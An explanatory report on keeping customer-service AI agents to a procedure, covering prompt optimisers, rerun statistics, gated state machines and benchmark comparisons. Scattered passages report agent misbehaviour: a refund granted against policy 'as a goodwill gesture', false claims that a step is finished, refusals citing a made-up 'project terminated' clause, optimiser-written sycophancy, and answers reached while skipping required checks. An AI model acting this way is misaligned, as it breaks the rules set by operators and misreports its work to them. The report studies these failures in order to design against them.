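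| Agent | First version compiled | Hidden tests passed | Revised version compiled | Hidden tests passed | Old behaviour kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 3 of 3 | 97.6% | 2 of 3 | 62.5% | 94.2% |
| Data analysis | 3 of 3 | 96.6% | 2 of 3 | 88.3% | 98.7% |
| Incident response | 2 of 3 | 95.2% | 2 of 3 | 80.3% | 97.3% |
| Expense approval | 3 of 3 | 99.2% | 1 of 3 | 81.8% | 100% |
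| All | 11 of 12 | 97.3% | 7 of 12 | 77.7% | 97.2% |

A run took 30 to 60 minutes and usually cost $2 to $3. Before editing, the prompts passed between 0% and 90% of the visible tests, so the loop was useful.

The percentages cover only the runs that compiled. Five of the twelve runs on the revised versions did not, so the 78% average overstates how dependable those versions are. Even a successful run could produce a poor agent. The worst passed every visible test but only 51% of its hidden ones. Customer support, the closest of the four to the airline, had the lowest average after revision.

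The agents kept nearly all their old behaviour but failed more than a fifth of the revised hidden tests. The most likely explanation is that the new rules worked for the visible examples but not for variations on them. Some of the hidden tests may also have been wrong, since a model wrote them. An organisation that changes its refund policy should therefore test the new rule with many differently worded examples and check that the old rules still hold.

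Rehan used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for every role. If the model misread a clause, it could put the same mistake into the prompt, the visible tests and the hidden tests, and the agent would pass them all. The model also tended to avoid writing abusive messages, so a person would have to supply those. Rehan did not measure how much the hidden tests or the faulty prompts contributed, and did not compare the optimiser with any other.

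### Why some runs never compiled

In the four failed runs with usable records, the agent passed between 95% and 98% of the visible tests and had only one or two left to fix.

Fixing one test often broke another, and fixing that one broke the first again. The cause was usually an ambiguous specification. For example, a manager might ask the data-analysis agent for the "top customers" without saying whether she means by revenue or by number of orders. If one test requires the agent to ask which she means and another requires it to answer straight away, no prompt can pass both. TestSmith had written conflicting tests in two of the failed revised runs, and PromptSmith ran out of rounds in the other three.

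Rehan suggests that more rounds or a human clarification would have made these runs succeed. But more rounds cannot resolve a true contradiction, and they give PromptSmith more chances to find a wording that fits the tests by accident. A run that goes back and forth is still useful because it shows the policy's owner which clause needs a decision.

### How many reruns are enough?

Rehan's experiments ran each test once per round and stopped as soon as everything passed. Since a model's output varies, this favours lucky runs. Take a suite of 47 visible tests, the typical number for the first customer-support agent, and suppose that the agent has a 98% chance of passing each one. If the tests are independent, it passes them all with probability

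0.98⁴⁷ ≈ 0.39.

Over six rounds, the chance that the agent passes every test in at least one round is 1 − 0.61⁶, or about 95%. The prompt would then compile even if PromptSmith never improved it, and the agent would still fail each kind of request one time in 50.

The remedy is to rerun the tests. For risky cases such as identity checks, Rehan recommends 50 reruns of each test with no failures allowed, though the experiments did not include this. To find out what 50 clean runs prove, suppose that the agent's true failure rate on the test is p. It passes 50 times in a row with probability (1 − p)⁵⁰. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

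(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

The agent could still be failing on almost 6% of such requests. For larger numbers of clean runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives roughly the upper limit on the failure rate.

| Reruns, all passed | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For ordinary cases, Rehan recommends ten reruns and a pass rate of at least 90%. This is a weak test, because an agent that fails one time in five would still pass at least nine of the ten runs about 38% of the time.

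Reruns also use the same record and the same words, so they measure only how much the agent varies on one conversation. Three thousand clean runs of the false-claim test would not show what the agent does when the customer phrases her claim in a way nobody tested. An airline has to divide its testing budget between rerunning tests and writing more varied ones.

### Optimisers that tune a prompt to a score

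Rehan's method is one of a family of tools that rewrite prompts automatically. Most need only example tasks and a score, not a policy or decision tree. An early one was DSPy, a framework released in 2023. Developers describe the inputs and outputs of each model call, and the software works out the prompt. Its optimiser MIPROv2 proposes instructions, tries them on small batches of tasks, and uses the scores to predict which will do best.

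*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) added feedback in words. Its optimiser, also called GEPA, runs the current prompt on a few tasks, then uses a second model to diagnose the failures from the full record, including any error messages, and rewrite the prompt. If the new version scores better on the same tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set. It also keeps prompts that do best on some tasks, even if their average is lower, so that the search does not settle too early on one approach. GEPA improved scores by 13% across its test tasks, compared with 5.6% for MIPROv2. Those tasks included mathematics, question answering and following instructions, but not customer service under a company policy.

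Tuning prompts against test tasks has brought little or no gain on customer service. Ren, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *POLCA*, tuned extra instructions for Gemini 2.0 Flash on ten of τ-bench's retail tasks. The prompt optimiser GEPA raised success on those ten from 35% to 56%, but on the other 105 tasks only from 39% to 42%. Their own optimiser, POLCA, repeatedly re-evaluates its best prompts instead of relying on one score, but it reached only 42.5% on the 105 tasks.

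Newer models show no clear benefit either. In *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) used GEPA and two other optimisers to rewrite a short hand-written procedure that required the agent to check its work before saying it was finished. The table gives the success rate on 75 customer-service tasks from τ³-bench, averaged over three runs.

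| Model | No procedure | Hand-written | GEPA | SkillOpt | SkillAdam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 73.8% | 76.4% | 75.6% | 79.1% | 75.1% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 64.9% | 69.3% | 65.3% | 63.1% | 64.9% |

Five of the six optimised procedures did worse than the one they started from. Scores had improved during tuning, which Zhou and colleagues traced to luck. Trying several prompts on 30 tasks and keeping the best will usually produce a higher score, even if all the prompts are equally good. In simulations where the new prompt was identical to the old one, a rule that accepts any prompt with a higher score in one run accepted it 24% to 41% of the time. Requiring the new prompt to win twice cut this to 6% to 17%, but also ruled out some real improvements.

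A small test set can also hide a real difference. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts tied on 24 development examples and then differed by eight points on 120 new ones.

Optimised prompts also tend to grow, and models follow rules less reliably as the rules accumulate. Of the 97 edits that Zhou and colleagues scored, 91 made the procedure longer. About half the added rules required the agent to re-check its work, and across all their benchmarks the agents read about 16% more input. Extra checking might make an agent skip fewer required lookups, but this study and *POLCA* scored only the final result, so neither could detect that.

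Some of the text that tuning adds to a prompt is memorised answers. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, used GEPA to tune the prompt of a GPT-5.5 agent that performs technical tasks on a computer. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first round of tuning and 195 after the second, and it included details specific to the tuning tasks. After the first round, the agent's success rate rose from 62.5% to 70.8% on the 12 tuned tasks. The published rates imply that it succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts on ten new tasks, compared with 10 of 20 for the original agent. These samples are small, but *MAGE* (2026) reports a larger drop. After tuning on 30 examples, GEPA's prompts scored 34%, while the prompt it started from scored 62%.

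An optimiser can guard against this. The one in *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) is instructed never to copy test inputs or expected answers into the prompt. Wang and colleagues also tested their own company's optimiser, which rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already do. The resulting agent succeeded in 13 of the 20 attempts on new tasks. But this optimiser could change the agent's code as well as its prompt, so the comparison with GEPA does not isolate the effect of regression checks. Such checks are still worth having for a company with an existing refund policy, because they can help stop a new instruction that fixes one complaint from undoing a rule that already works.

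### Rules that the score leaves out

A score such as customer satisfaction covers only part of what an airline wants. Confirming before cancelling might not count towards the score at all, so optimising for the score would do nothing to preserve that rule.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5. Their starting prompt asked for a JSON-only reply with valid citations, a short answer, and a fixed word if the question was unanswerable. The optimisers GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad received a score only for correct answers. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, accuracy rose from 19% to between 41% and 54%, but violations of the citation rule also rose, by 11 to 42 percentage points.

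The new prompts led the model to write out its reasoning before the JSON, so a limit of 200 tokens cut off many replies before they reached an answer. Han and Kim counted each cut-off reply as breaking every rule about content. When they raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, the model followed those rules about as well as it had before the tuning.

Results were worse for the format rule. Even with the higher limit, 26% to 62% of replies under the optimised prompts opened with reasoning, compared with 3% under the original prompt. Most of the original replies also broke the rule, but only by wrapping the JSON in code markers that software can easily remove. The optimised prompts still contained the key wording of the requirements in 61 of 63 cases. So a manager can't tell whether the agent follows the confirmation rule by checking that it is still in the prompt.

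Scoring the rule directly helps, but it can lower accuracy. When Han and Kim gave zero to any reply that broke a requirement, GEPA's share of strictly valid replies rose from 19% to 74%, and its accuracy fell by six points. MIPROv2 returned the original prompt. These tests did not involve an agent with tools, so the effect of optimisers on rules such as asking for confirmation remains unmeasured.

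An optimiser may write bad behaviour into a prompt if the score rewards that behaviour. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, Biddulph and colleagues (2026) gave the optimiser GEPA a deliberately flawed score that rewarded agreeing with false beliefs, but only when the user was trusting. The resulting prompt told the model to infer from past conversations whether the user was trusting or sceptical, and to confirm a trusting user's suspicions. The instruction was in plain English, so a reader could find and delete it. Removing such passages generally reduced the bad behaviour and kept the legitimate improvements.

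An airline that rewards its agent for satisfied customers could look for the same kind of instruction, such as one to waive the insurance rule for anyone who complains. But the inspection can miss this behaviour if the model already gives in to complaints without being told to, because the optimiser can then get the same result without writing the instruction.

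## How do gated steps hold an agent to a procedure, and must the gate block?

Prompting leaves the model to work out which steps it has finished and which comes next. An organisation can instead track the current step with a workflow, which is software outside the model. Programmers build the workflow from a procedure, which prescribes the order of steps and the conditions for moving between them. Companies often call this a standard operating procedure (SOP). The workflow can include gates, which the agent may pass only when a stated condition holds.

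### The cancellation as a state machine

Most workflows are state machines. A state machine has a fixed list of states, one of which is current, and conditions for moving from one state to another. For the airline, it might look like this:

| State | What happens | Condition for moving on | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the booking | The agent asks for the booking number and calls `get_reservation_details` | The airline's system returns a record | Check the rules |
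| Check the rules | Software compares the record with the refund rules | The ticket qualifies, or it does not | Ask for confirmation, or Decline |
| Ask for confirmation | The agent says which booking it will cancel and what the customer will get back | The customer says yes, or says no | Cancel, or End |
| Cancel | The agent calls `cancel_reservation` | The system reports success | End |
| Decline | The agent explains why the ticket does not qualify | The agent has sent the explanation | End |

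The software also records the booking number, the result of the check and the customer's answer. The model still writes every message to the customer, but the software accepts `cancel_reservation` only in the "Cancel" state. If the customer with the uninsured, three-day-old ticket insists that she booked this morning, the workflow still moves to "Decline" because it takes the time of purchase from the airline's record.

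The designer also has to allow for customers changing their minds. If the customer says yes and then adds that she meant a different booking, the workflow should return to "Find the booking". Otherwise her confirmation would carry over to a ticket that nobody has checked.

*StateFlow* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used state machines for tasks such as querying a database. It chose the next state by looking for text such as "Error" in a tool's output, or by asking a model when the output varied too much for text matching. *SOP-Agent* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2025) offered the model only the functions that belonged to the possible next steps, but GPT-4 still sometimes ignored the procedure. In a simulated household, the procedure was to pick up an object and examine it under a desk lamp, but GPT-4 tended to pick up the lamp. Limiting the available functions could not prevent this mistake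 because both are `take` actions. *FlowAgent* (Shi and colleagues, 2025) advised the model before each decision and could also reject the action the model then proposed.

### Who decides that a step is done

A workflow needs a way to check that the agent has finished a step. The simplest is to ask the model, but a model that wrongly reports a step as done would then pass the gate. *StateGate* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents on long tasks that skip a step, and others that report a result with nothing to support it.

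A gate can instead require evidence. In StateGate, the agent can write down what it claims to have done, but a separate program decides whether the workflow moves on by checking for the files that the step should have produced. For the airline, the evidence of a lookup is a response from `get_reservation_details` for the right booking number. Requiring this response would prevent many of the near-misses described earlier, where an agent accepted the customer's word and happened to be right.

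Confirmation is harder to verify because a customer's written reply can be ambiguous. "Fine, I suppose, but what about my bag?" may or may not mean yes. If a model interprets the reply, the gate is only as reliable as that interpretation. With a "Cancel this booking" button, the software could check whether the customer clicked it.

Huang and colleagues suggest four questions for deciding whether to move a rule out of the prompt and into a gate. Can a program check whether the agent has met the rule? Is there lasting evidence? Does the rule apply at the boundary between two stages? Would deleting the sentence from the prompt lose anything else? The 24-hour rule passes the first three, but the agent also needs it to explain a refusal, so the airline should keep the sentence in the prompt even after adding the gate. A rule about being tactful fails the first and has to stay in the prompt.

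### Showing, telling and blocking

Software that tracks the current step could show the agent the state of the task, or tell it what to do next, instead of blocking anything. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) compared these options with the same model and tasks.

A simulated user gave the agent a plan for buying equipment, with steps such as choosing a supplier and placing the order. Some steps had to wait for others. Over 44 turns, the user asked for steps out of order or before they were possible, cancelled one, and changed what another depended on. The user also mentioned finished steps again and once clearly ordered the agent to redo one. To carry out a step, the agent had to write a receipt containing the step's code and the work-order number from the user's latest message.

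A program checked the receipts. A conversation counted as a success only if the agent carried out every due step exactly once, did nothing blocked, cancelled or unrequested, and redid the step when ordered to. The researchers tried four set-ups:

- The agent had only the plan and the conversation so far.
- Software added an accurate checklist to every user message, showing which steps were done, ready, waiting or cancelled.
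- Software added one instruction to the user's message, such as "already DONE. Do not redo it".
- Software added the same instruction and also rejected any booking that broke the rules.

The instructions and the gate relied on a state machine that the model itself extracted from the plan. A separate model call, the matcher, identified which step each message was about. The table gives the success rate over 128 conversations with ten-step plans.

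| What the agent received | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Accurate checklist | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Instruction at each turn | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Instruction and blocking gate | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

When the models ran without reasoning, telling them what the state implied helped much more than showing them the state. Blocking added a further 30 points for the smaller model and 14 for the larger one. Part of the larger model's gain depends on the scoring, which counted a receipt as a booking even when the model quoted it in a refusal. When the researchers excluded those cases, instructions alone scored 0.90, and the gate's advantage was no longer statistically clear.

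The gate's high score mainly measures how accurately the software tracked the task and is little evidence of how the model behaved. A simple script with no memory, which tried to book every step the user mentioned, scored 0.99 behind the same gate.

The extra control added few tokens. In one version of the test, the agent used about 8% fewer tokens with instructions or a gate than with the conversation alone, because its replies were shorter. The matcher's calls added back roughly that many tokens at most. The checklist raised the agent's token use by a third.

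### A finished step that gets booked again

In one conversation, the agent obtained an insurance certificate for a delivery and booked the work under order #W1941. Five turns later, the user asked it to sort out the delivery insurance and gave a new order number, #W7375. Under the plan, each step happens once, and the agent should confirm a finished step unless the user explicitly orders a redo, which this user had not done.

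Given only the conversation, the agent booked the step again. Given the checklist, it noted that the step was "already marked DONE" but still booked it again. Given the instruction, it replied that the work was complete under #W1941 and nothing more was needed. The agent behind the gate also cited the old receipt, so the gate had nothing to block. An airline's agent that repeated a completed step could pay the same refund twice.

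To find out why this happens, Zhang and colleagues replayed 248 such moments with Qwen3-235B, changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Replies that booked the step again |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| Accurate checklist added to the user's message | 10% |
| "Already done" instruction added to the user's message | 1% |
| Same instruction placed in the system prompt | 9% |
| Agent's earlier receipt rewritten as ordinary prose | 36% |
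| Agent's earlier reply erased | 79% |

In most of the failures, the model never mentioned that the step was finished. It confirmed that the prerequisites were complete and booked the work as if the order were new. The best protection against a repeat booking already in the conversation was the model's own earlier receipt. This may explain why an agent that kept its own unchecked status list did better over whole conversations than one that received the accurate checklist (0.70 against 0.55). But keeping a list did not solve the problem, since nearly all the repeated bookings came when the agent's own list already marked the step as done.

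Moving the turn-by-turn instructions from the user's message to the system prompt reduced success from 0.84 to 0.39. A company that uses such instructions should therefore try putting them next to the request they apply to.

### What can replace a gate, and what can break one

Reasoning before each reply made the gate less necessary, but only when the plan stated that each step happens once. With reasoning and only the conversation to work from, Qwen3-235B succeeded in 80% of conversations when the plan included this rule, and in 29% in an earlier version of the test that omitted it. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, completed all 32 of its conversations with reasoning and the rule, and 16 of 32 without the rule. These results suggest that a strong model with a clear rule can do without a gate on a task like this, although 32 successes in 32 runs are still consistent with a failure rate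 of up to about 9%.

Instructions work only if the model obeys them. When the software told the agent not to carry out a step, Qwen3.6-35B complied 85% of the time, Qwen3-235B 95%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro every time. A gate works even if the model doesn't obey, provided the gate's information is correct. When the gate's record was deliberately corrupted, for example by marking unfinished steps as done, success fell from 0.98 to 0.41 at about two errors per conversation. Most of the drop came from the agent obeying wrong instructions, such as being told that a step was already done.

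A small error in understanding the user can do similar harm. When another model reworded the requests, the matcher still picked the right step 98% of the time. But it had to do this 19 times per conversation, and one mistake was enough for a failure. Success fell from 0.92 to 0.58 with instructions and from 1.00 to 0.78 with the gate. The agents without a matcher did about as well as before. Nearly all the errors came from one phrase, "the major equipment acquisition", which the matcher assigned to the wrong step. The agent could understand the phrase, but it followed the software's instruction.

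A block can also mislead the user if the agent learns of it too late. The gate originally reported a rejected booking to the agent only at the next turn, after the agent had replied. With Qwen3.6-35B, 70 of 86 rejected bookings looked complete to the user. The researchers then had the gate report the rejection before the agent wrote its reply, and no such cases occurred among 89 rejections. An airline's gate that rejects a cancellation should likewise return the reason before the agent replies to the customer.

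### When blocking helps and when it does harm

Zhang and colleagues tried the same approach on τ²-bench's airline tasks. A model turned the airline's policy into 16 rules, and software checked each proposed change against those rules and the database. In every version, the agent's system prompt contained the full policy. Each row of the table covers 100 conversations with Qwen3-235B, run without reasoning.

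| Control | Success rate | Rule-breaking changes carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.39 | 26 |
| Software shows which rules apply to the record | 0.52 | 4 |
| Software warns once, but a repeated call goes through | 0.49 | 8 |
| Software blocks the call | 0.54 | 0 |

The three kinds of control had similar success rates, though the number of tasks was small. Only blocking stopped every breach that the rules could detect, and any breach the rules didn't cover would not have been counted. In one conversation where the agent could override the warning, the simulated customer said that a colleague had already promised a refund. The agent acknowledged that the booking did not qualify but cancelled it "as a goodwill gesture". When the gate blocked a similar request in another task, the agent explained the four grounds for cancelling and why none applied.

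The gate made no clear difference for Qwen3.6-35B, which scored 0.73 without it and 0.755 with it. Only 7 of the model's 200 conversations without the gate contained a violation that the gate could detect. More often, the model chose the wrong flight or payment method when making a change the customer was entitled to. An airline can estimate a gate's value beforehand by running the rules over old conversations and counting the calls the gate would have stopped.

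Blocking hurt performance on PM-Bench, a test in which the agent works through a simulated week and has to notice when each planned task is due. The cue is often a remark in a story, so the gate had to rely on a model to interpret the text. With Qwen3.6-35B, the gate rejected about 22 actions per run, including 17 correct ones. The agent's score, which penalizes missed and badly timed tasks, fell from 0.63 to 0.55. A plain list of pending tasks and their cues raised it to 0.72. All runs used the same simulated week, so the exact figures may not carry over to other scenarios.

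For the airline, this favours blocking on facts recorded in a database, such as the time of purchase. Deciding whether a customer's message amounts to a bereavement claim requires interpretation, so the software could show the agent the relevant rule or pass the case to a person instead of blocking on a model's guess.

### Why a gate cannot force an action

A gate can only refuse actions that the agent proposes, so it can't refuse anything when the agent does nothing. In 1,280 gated conversations with Qwen3-235B, run in ten sets, the agent failed to complete a due step 68 times. In 35 cases the software had wrongly marked the step as blocked. In the other 33 the step was open, but the agent declined to do it or wrote the wrong receipt. Nine of the refusals cited a "project terminated" clause that did not exist.

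Computer scientists worked out this limit long before language models. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, characterised the policies that software can enforce by watching a program run. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, in *More Enforceable Security Policies*, explain that a monitor that can only stop the program is limited to safety properties, rules of the form "nothing bad happens". Once a sequence of actions σ has broken such a rule P, nothing that follows can repair it:

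if σ violates P, then every longer sequence that begins with σ also violates P.

A gate can enforce "Never cancel before the customer confirms" by refusing the cancellation until the customer has confirmed. With "Send every customer a survey", there is no wrong action to refuse, because the agent could still send the survey at any point before the conversation ends. The workflow could forbid the agent to close the conversation before sending the survey, but the customer can leave first.

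Bauer and colleagues show that a monitor can enforce more policies if it can also insert actions. Such a monitor waits for a signal that the program is about to stop, then performs any required actions that are missing. However, it can insert only actions it is able to perform. For example, it cannot sign a document without the signer's private key. Similarly, an airline's software can look up a booking or send a survey by itself, but it cannot consent on the customer's behalf.

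According to Windows Report's *Salesforce Moves Away From LLM Use Over Enterprise AI Reliability Concerns*, the home-security company Vivint had an AI system, built on Salesforce's software, that did not consistently send customers their satisfaction surveys. Salesforce replaced the model's decision with a fixed trigger, so that software sends the survey when a set condition occurs. A gate would not have helped, because the fault was a missing action. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* reports that executives also cited the models' randomness and tendency to ignore specific instructions as reasons for using more fixed rules. The company denied that it was retreating from language models.

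A developer can go further and have ordinary code run the whole procedure. In *LLM-as-Code*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that the program run every required step in order and call the model only for tasks such as interpreting or writing text. Their agent completed 86.8% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, within 15 steps per task. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 72.1% on the public leaderboard with up to 100 steps. Their system also gave the model a shorter history to read, so the fixed order may not explain the whole gain. Qi and colleagues accept that a model-led agent may be better suited to open-ended work with no known structure.

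### Agent Script

Salesforce's Agent Script, a language for defining agents on the Agentforce platform, combines gates with forced steps. It has been generally available since February 2026. In *Agentforce's Agent Script*, Salesforce engineer Elijah ben Izzy says that early agents relied on prompts like "do X, then Y, then Z", which were hard to trust with security or critical business operations. With Agent Script, a developer writes fixed logic and instructions for the model in the same file, and a state machine runs it.

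Its gate is a condition called `available when`. In Salesforce's example of a bank transfer, the `execute_transfer` action is missing from the model's list of tools until a variable called `validation_passed` is true. The variable starts as false, and code sets it to true only after checking the accounts, the amount, the transfer limit and the balance. Salesforce warns developers never to let the model set such a variable, because the gate would then depend on the model's own report. A second variable stores the reason for a failed check so the agent can explain it to the customer.

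The gate stays open after the action has run. If `validation_passed` stays true, the model may call the transfer again, much as Qwen3-235B booked the insurance twice. The developer has to reset the variable or add another to record that the transfer has happened.

Forced steps go in a block called `before_reasoning`, which runs without the model's involvement. It suits identity checks and record lookups, but it runs again after every tool call and every new message. A survey placed there would be sent several times unless the developer added a check for whether it had already been sent.

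The `after_reasoning` block, which runs once the model has replied, is an unreliable place for the survey because the platform skips it when the agent shows an action's output directly to the user. Salesforce therefore recommends moving any logic that must run to the start of the next stage. A survey after the last stage has no next stage, so it is safer to send it from outside the agent, for example when the company's system marks the case as closed.

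## Do gated steps work better than giving the model the whole procedure at once?

Software that tracks the current step can also control what the model reads. For example, when the airline's workflow reaches "Ask for confirmation", the software could give the model only the instructions and tools for that step. The alternative is to put the whole procedure in the system prompt and let the model track the current step itself.

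Three studies published between January and October 2026 compared these designs, and their results seem to conflict. Stepwise delivery did clearly better in one study and clearly worse in another. In the third, it made agents follow the procedure more often, but most of the models gave fewer correct answers.

### JourneyBench: a gain when something goes wrong

*Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) introduced JourneyBench, a test with three procedures, for an online shop, a loan application and a phone company. A language model drafted ten procedures as flowcharts, five contact-centre workers checked each one, and the researchers used three of the four that passed every check. GPT-4o played the customer in 703 conversations. The researchers work for Observe.AI, which runs the stepwise design in its clients' contact centres, where it handles over 6,000 calls a day.

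The whole-procedure agent received the flowchart as if-then statements, along with every tool. The stepwise agent received the instructions and tools for one step at a time. After each tool call, code checked a condition, such as whether the loan's risk level was "acceptable", and loaded the next step.

A conversation scores zero if the agent leaves out a tool call, adds one or makes one out of order. Otherwise, the score is the share of details in the calls that the agent filled in correctly. Stepwise prompts raised GPT-4o's average score from 0.564 to 0.717 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.437 to 0.649. GPT-4o mini with stepwise prompts therefore scored higher than GPT-4o with the whole procedure. The table splits the scores by what happened in the conversation, with the whole-procedure score before each arrow and the stepwise score after it.

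| Model | Nothing goes wrong | A tool fails | The customer lacks a required detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.871 → 0.873 | 0.511 → 0.857 | 0.309 → 0.530 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.720 → 0.718 | 0.326 → 0.816 | 0.263 → 0.414 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.234 → 0.504 | 0.285 → 0.776 | 0.240 → 0.453 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.237 → 0.311 | 0.264 → 0.345 | 0.256 → 0.332 |

Gated steps didn't improve either GPT model's score when the conversation went smoothly. When a tool failed or a detail was missing, the agent should have stopped, but if it had the whole procedure it often carried on to later steps. The gated design kept the stepwise agent from using the tools for those steps, which accounts for much of its gain. That would be useful to an airline, but it doesn't show that the model understood the procedure better. Claude 3.5 Haiku's score, however, more than doubled even when the conversation went smoothly.

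With both designs, agents sometimes copied an example value from a tool's description instead of using what the customer had said, using a credit score of 700, for example, when the customer had said 720. This happened less often with stepwise prompts.

### The LangGraph comparison: more failures with steps

Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026), of i14 and the University of Melbourne, came to the opposite conclusion in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*. They wrote procedures for booking travel, fixing problems with Zoom, and handling insurance claims. For each procedure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the agent in 200 conversations per design, and Claude Sonnet also played the customer.

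The stepwise agent, built with LangGraph, a widely used library for agent workflows, added the current step's instructions to the system prompt. Where the procedure branched, an extra model call read the conversation and chose the branch. The other agent's system prompt contained the entire flowchart, which took about 4,000 tokens for the longest procedure.

Claude Sonnet then rated every conversation from 1 to 5 on five criteria, without knowing which design had produced it. The table counts a conversation as a failure if it scored 3 or less for completing the procedure. In the last two columns, the whole-procedure figure comes first.

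| Procedure | Steps | Failures, whole procedure | Failures, stepwise | Model calls per conversation | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 14 | 11.5% | 24% | 8.7 and 10.8 | $0.10 and $0.08 |
| Zoom support | 14 | 0.5% | 9% | 6.9 and 9.4 | $0.08 and $0.05 |
| Insurance claims | 55 | 5% | 17% | 10.0 and 17.3 | $0.22 and $0.17 |

The whole-procedure agent cost 1.3 to 1.4 times as much, because the full flowchart went into every call. It needed fewer calls, so its customers would probably have waited less.

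A Claude judge might prefer the looser style of a Claude agent that can write freely, so Dennis and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rescore all 1,200 conversations. Of the 15 comparisons (five criteria for each of three procedures), 11 significantly favoured the whole procedure and none favoured the steps. The whole procedure's advantage in naturalness almost disappeared, which suggests that the Claude judge did have this preference. The gap in task completion also shrank, from 0.30–0.36 points to 0.17–0.27. The failure rates in the table come only from the Claude judge, so they may overstate the difference.

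The stepwise agent's failures included loops and early endings. In one insurance claim, for a collision with a deer, it went back to questions the customer had already answered and never reached a settlement. Dennis and colleagues argue that the agent loses information when it sees one step at a time, but one of their examples illustrates this poorly. A travel agent treats €2,600 as the budget for a group of four, and the simulated customer objects that she meant €2,600 each, although in the published excerpt she had just called it the total for four people.

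These agents also had no tools, so the experiment did not test actions such as opening a booking record or paying a refund. Dennis and colleagues accept that stepwise control may still help weaker models and agents that use tools.

### The SOP-Bench study: more adherence, fewer right answers

In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) ran 15,475 trials on 13 procedures from SOP-Bench, a collection of industrial procedures with simulated tools. The tasks include classifying dangerous goods and checking the identity of business customers. They tested the small Ministral 3 8B and three much larger models, all with publicly downloadable weights.

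Both designs used the same text, which marked requirements with words such as MUST. The whole-procedure agent had it all in the system prompt. For the stepwise agent, a server released the steps in a fixed order, giving the next one when the model reported that it had finished the current one. The server relied on that report, unlike a gate that checks for evidence that the step was done.

Schabert and Peters counted an agent as following the procedure if it called at least half of the expected tools. The table covers the 12 procedures where they could apply this measure.

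| Model | Followed the procedure | Right answer, having followed it | Change in all right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 points |

Adherence rose for every model, but total accuracy fell for the three larger ones. Ministral's small gain in total accuracy could be due to chance. Its gain in the middle column is clearer, and comes mainly from trials where the model had previously abandoned the procedure and now followed it.

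The adherence result depends on the threshold. When Schabert and Peters required the agent to use every expected tool, adherence fell from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi K2.5. They caution that SOP-Bench doesn't list the tools each task needs, and that a list drawn from one design's successful runs makes the other design look worse. The evidence for better adherence is therefore solid for Ministral but uncertain for the larger models.

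The stepwise agent also had some help in the comparison. Schabert and Peters used its logs to find and correct mistakes in the procedures, and those logs came from the same tasks on which they later tested both agents. Its steps included advice that the other agent did not get, such as treating an empty tool response as a success.

Here the stepwise agent cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much as the other agent, because every step required another exchange with the server and each exchange sent the whole conversation to the model again. Whether steps save money depends on how the software delivers them.

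### Right answers reached without the prescribed steps

Much of the accuracy lost with stepwise delivery came from correct answers that agents had reached while skipping much of the procedure. When the prompt contained the whole procedure, 2.1–4.5% of trials ended in a correct answer even though the agent had called fewer than half of the expected tools. Stepwise delivery reduced that share to 0.2–0.3%.

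The problem was worst in the checks on business customers, where these unsupported answers made up 31% to 49% of each model's right answers. Giving the procedure one step at a time eliminated them for the three larger models, but did not always replace them with supported answers. DeepSeek V3.2's right answers fell from 73 out of 90 to 35. Only 37 of the original 73 had followed the procedure, so the model lost 36 unsupported answers and gained no supported ones. Kimi K2.5's supported answers rose from 37 to 54, though its total number of right answers fell from 71 to 54.

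A bank could reasonably prefer the agent with the lower total, because an approval without checks is no use to an auditor. A shortcut that works in a test may also fail in practice. Schabert and Peters excluded a warehouse procedure because its barcode tool contradicted the answer key in 41% of cases. In an earlier run with DeepSeek V3.2, the whole-procedure agent scored 57% on that procedure and the stepwise agent scored 45%, because the whole-procedure agent skipped the faulty tool and read the barcode result from the task data.

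Customer-service agents also reach the right result in the wrong way. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) of the travel-technology company Amadeus tested GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3 on τ-bench's shop and airline tasks. They found violations in 27% to 78% of the conversations that τ-bench had scored as successes. When they counted only successes without violations, the chance of succeeding in all four attempts was between 2% and 24%, depending on the model and the business.

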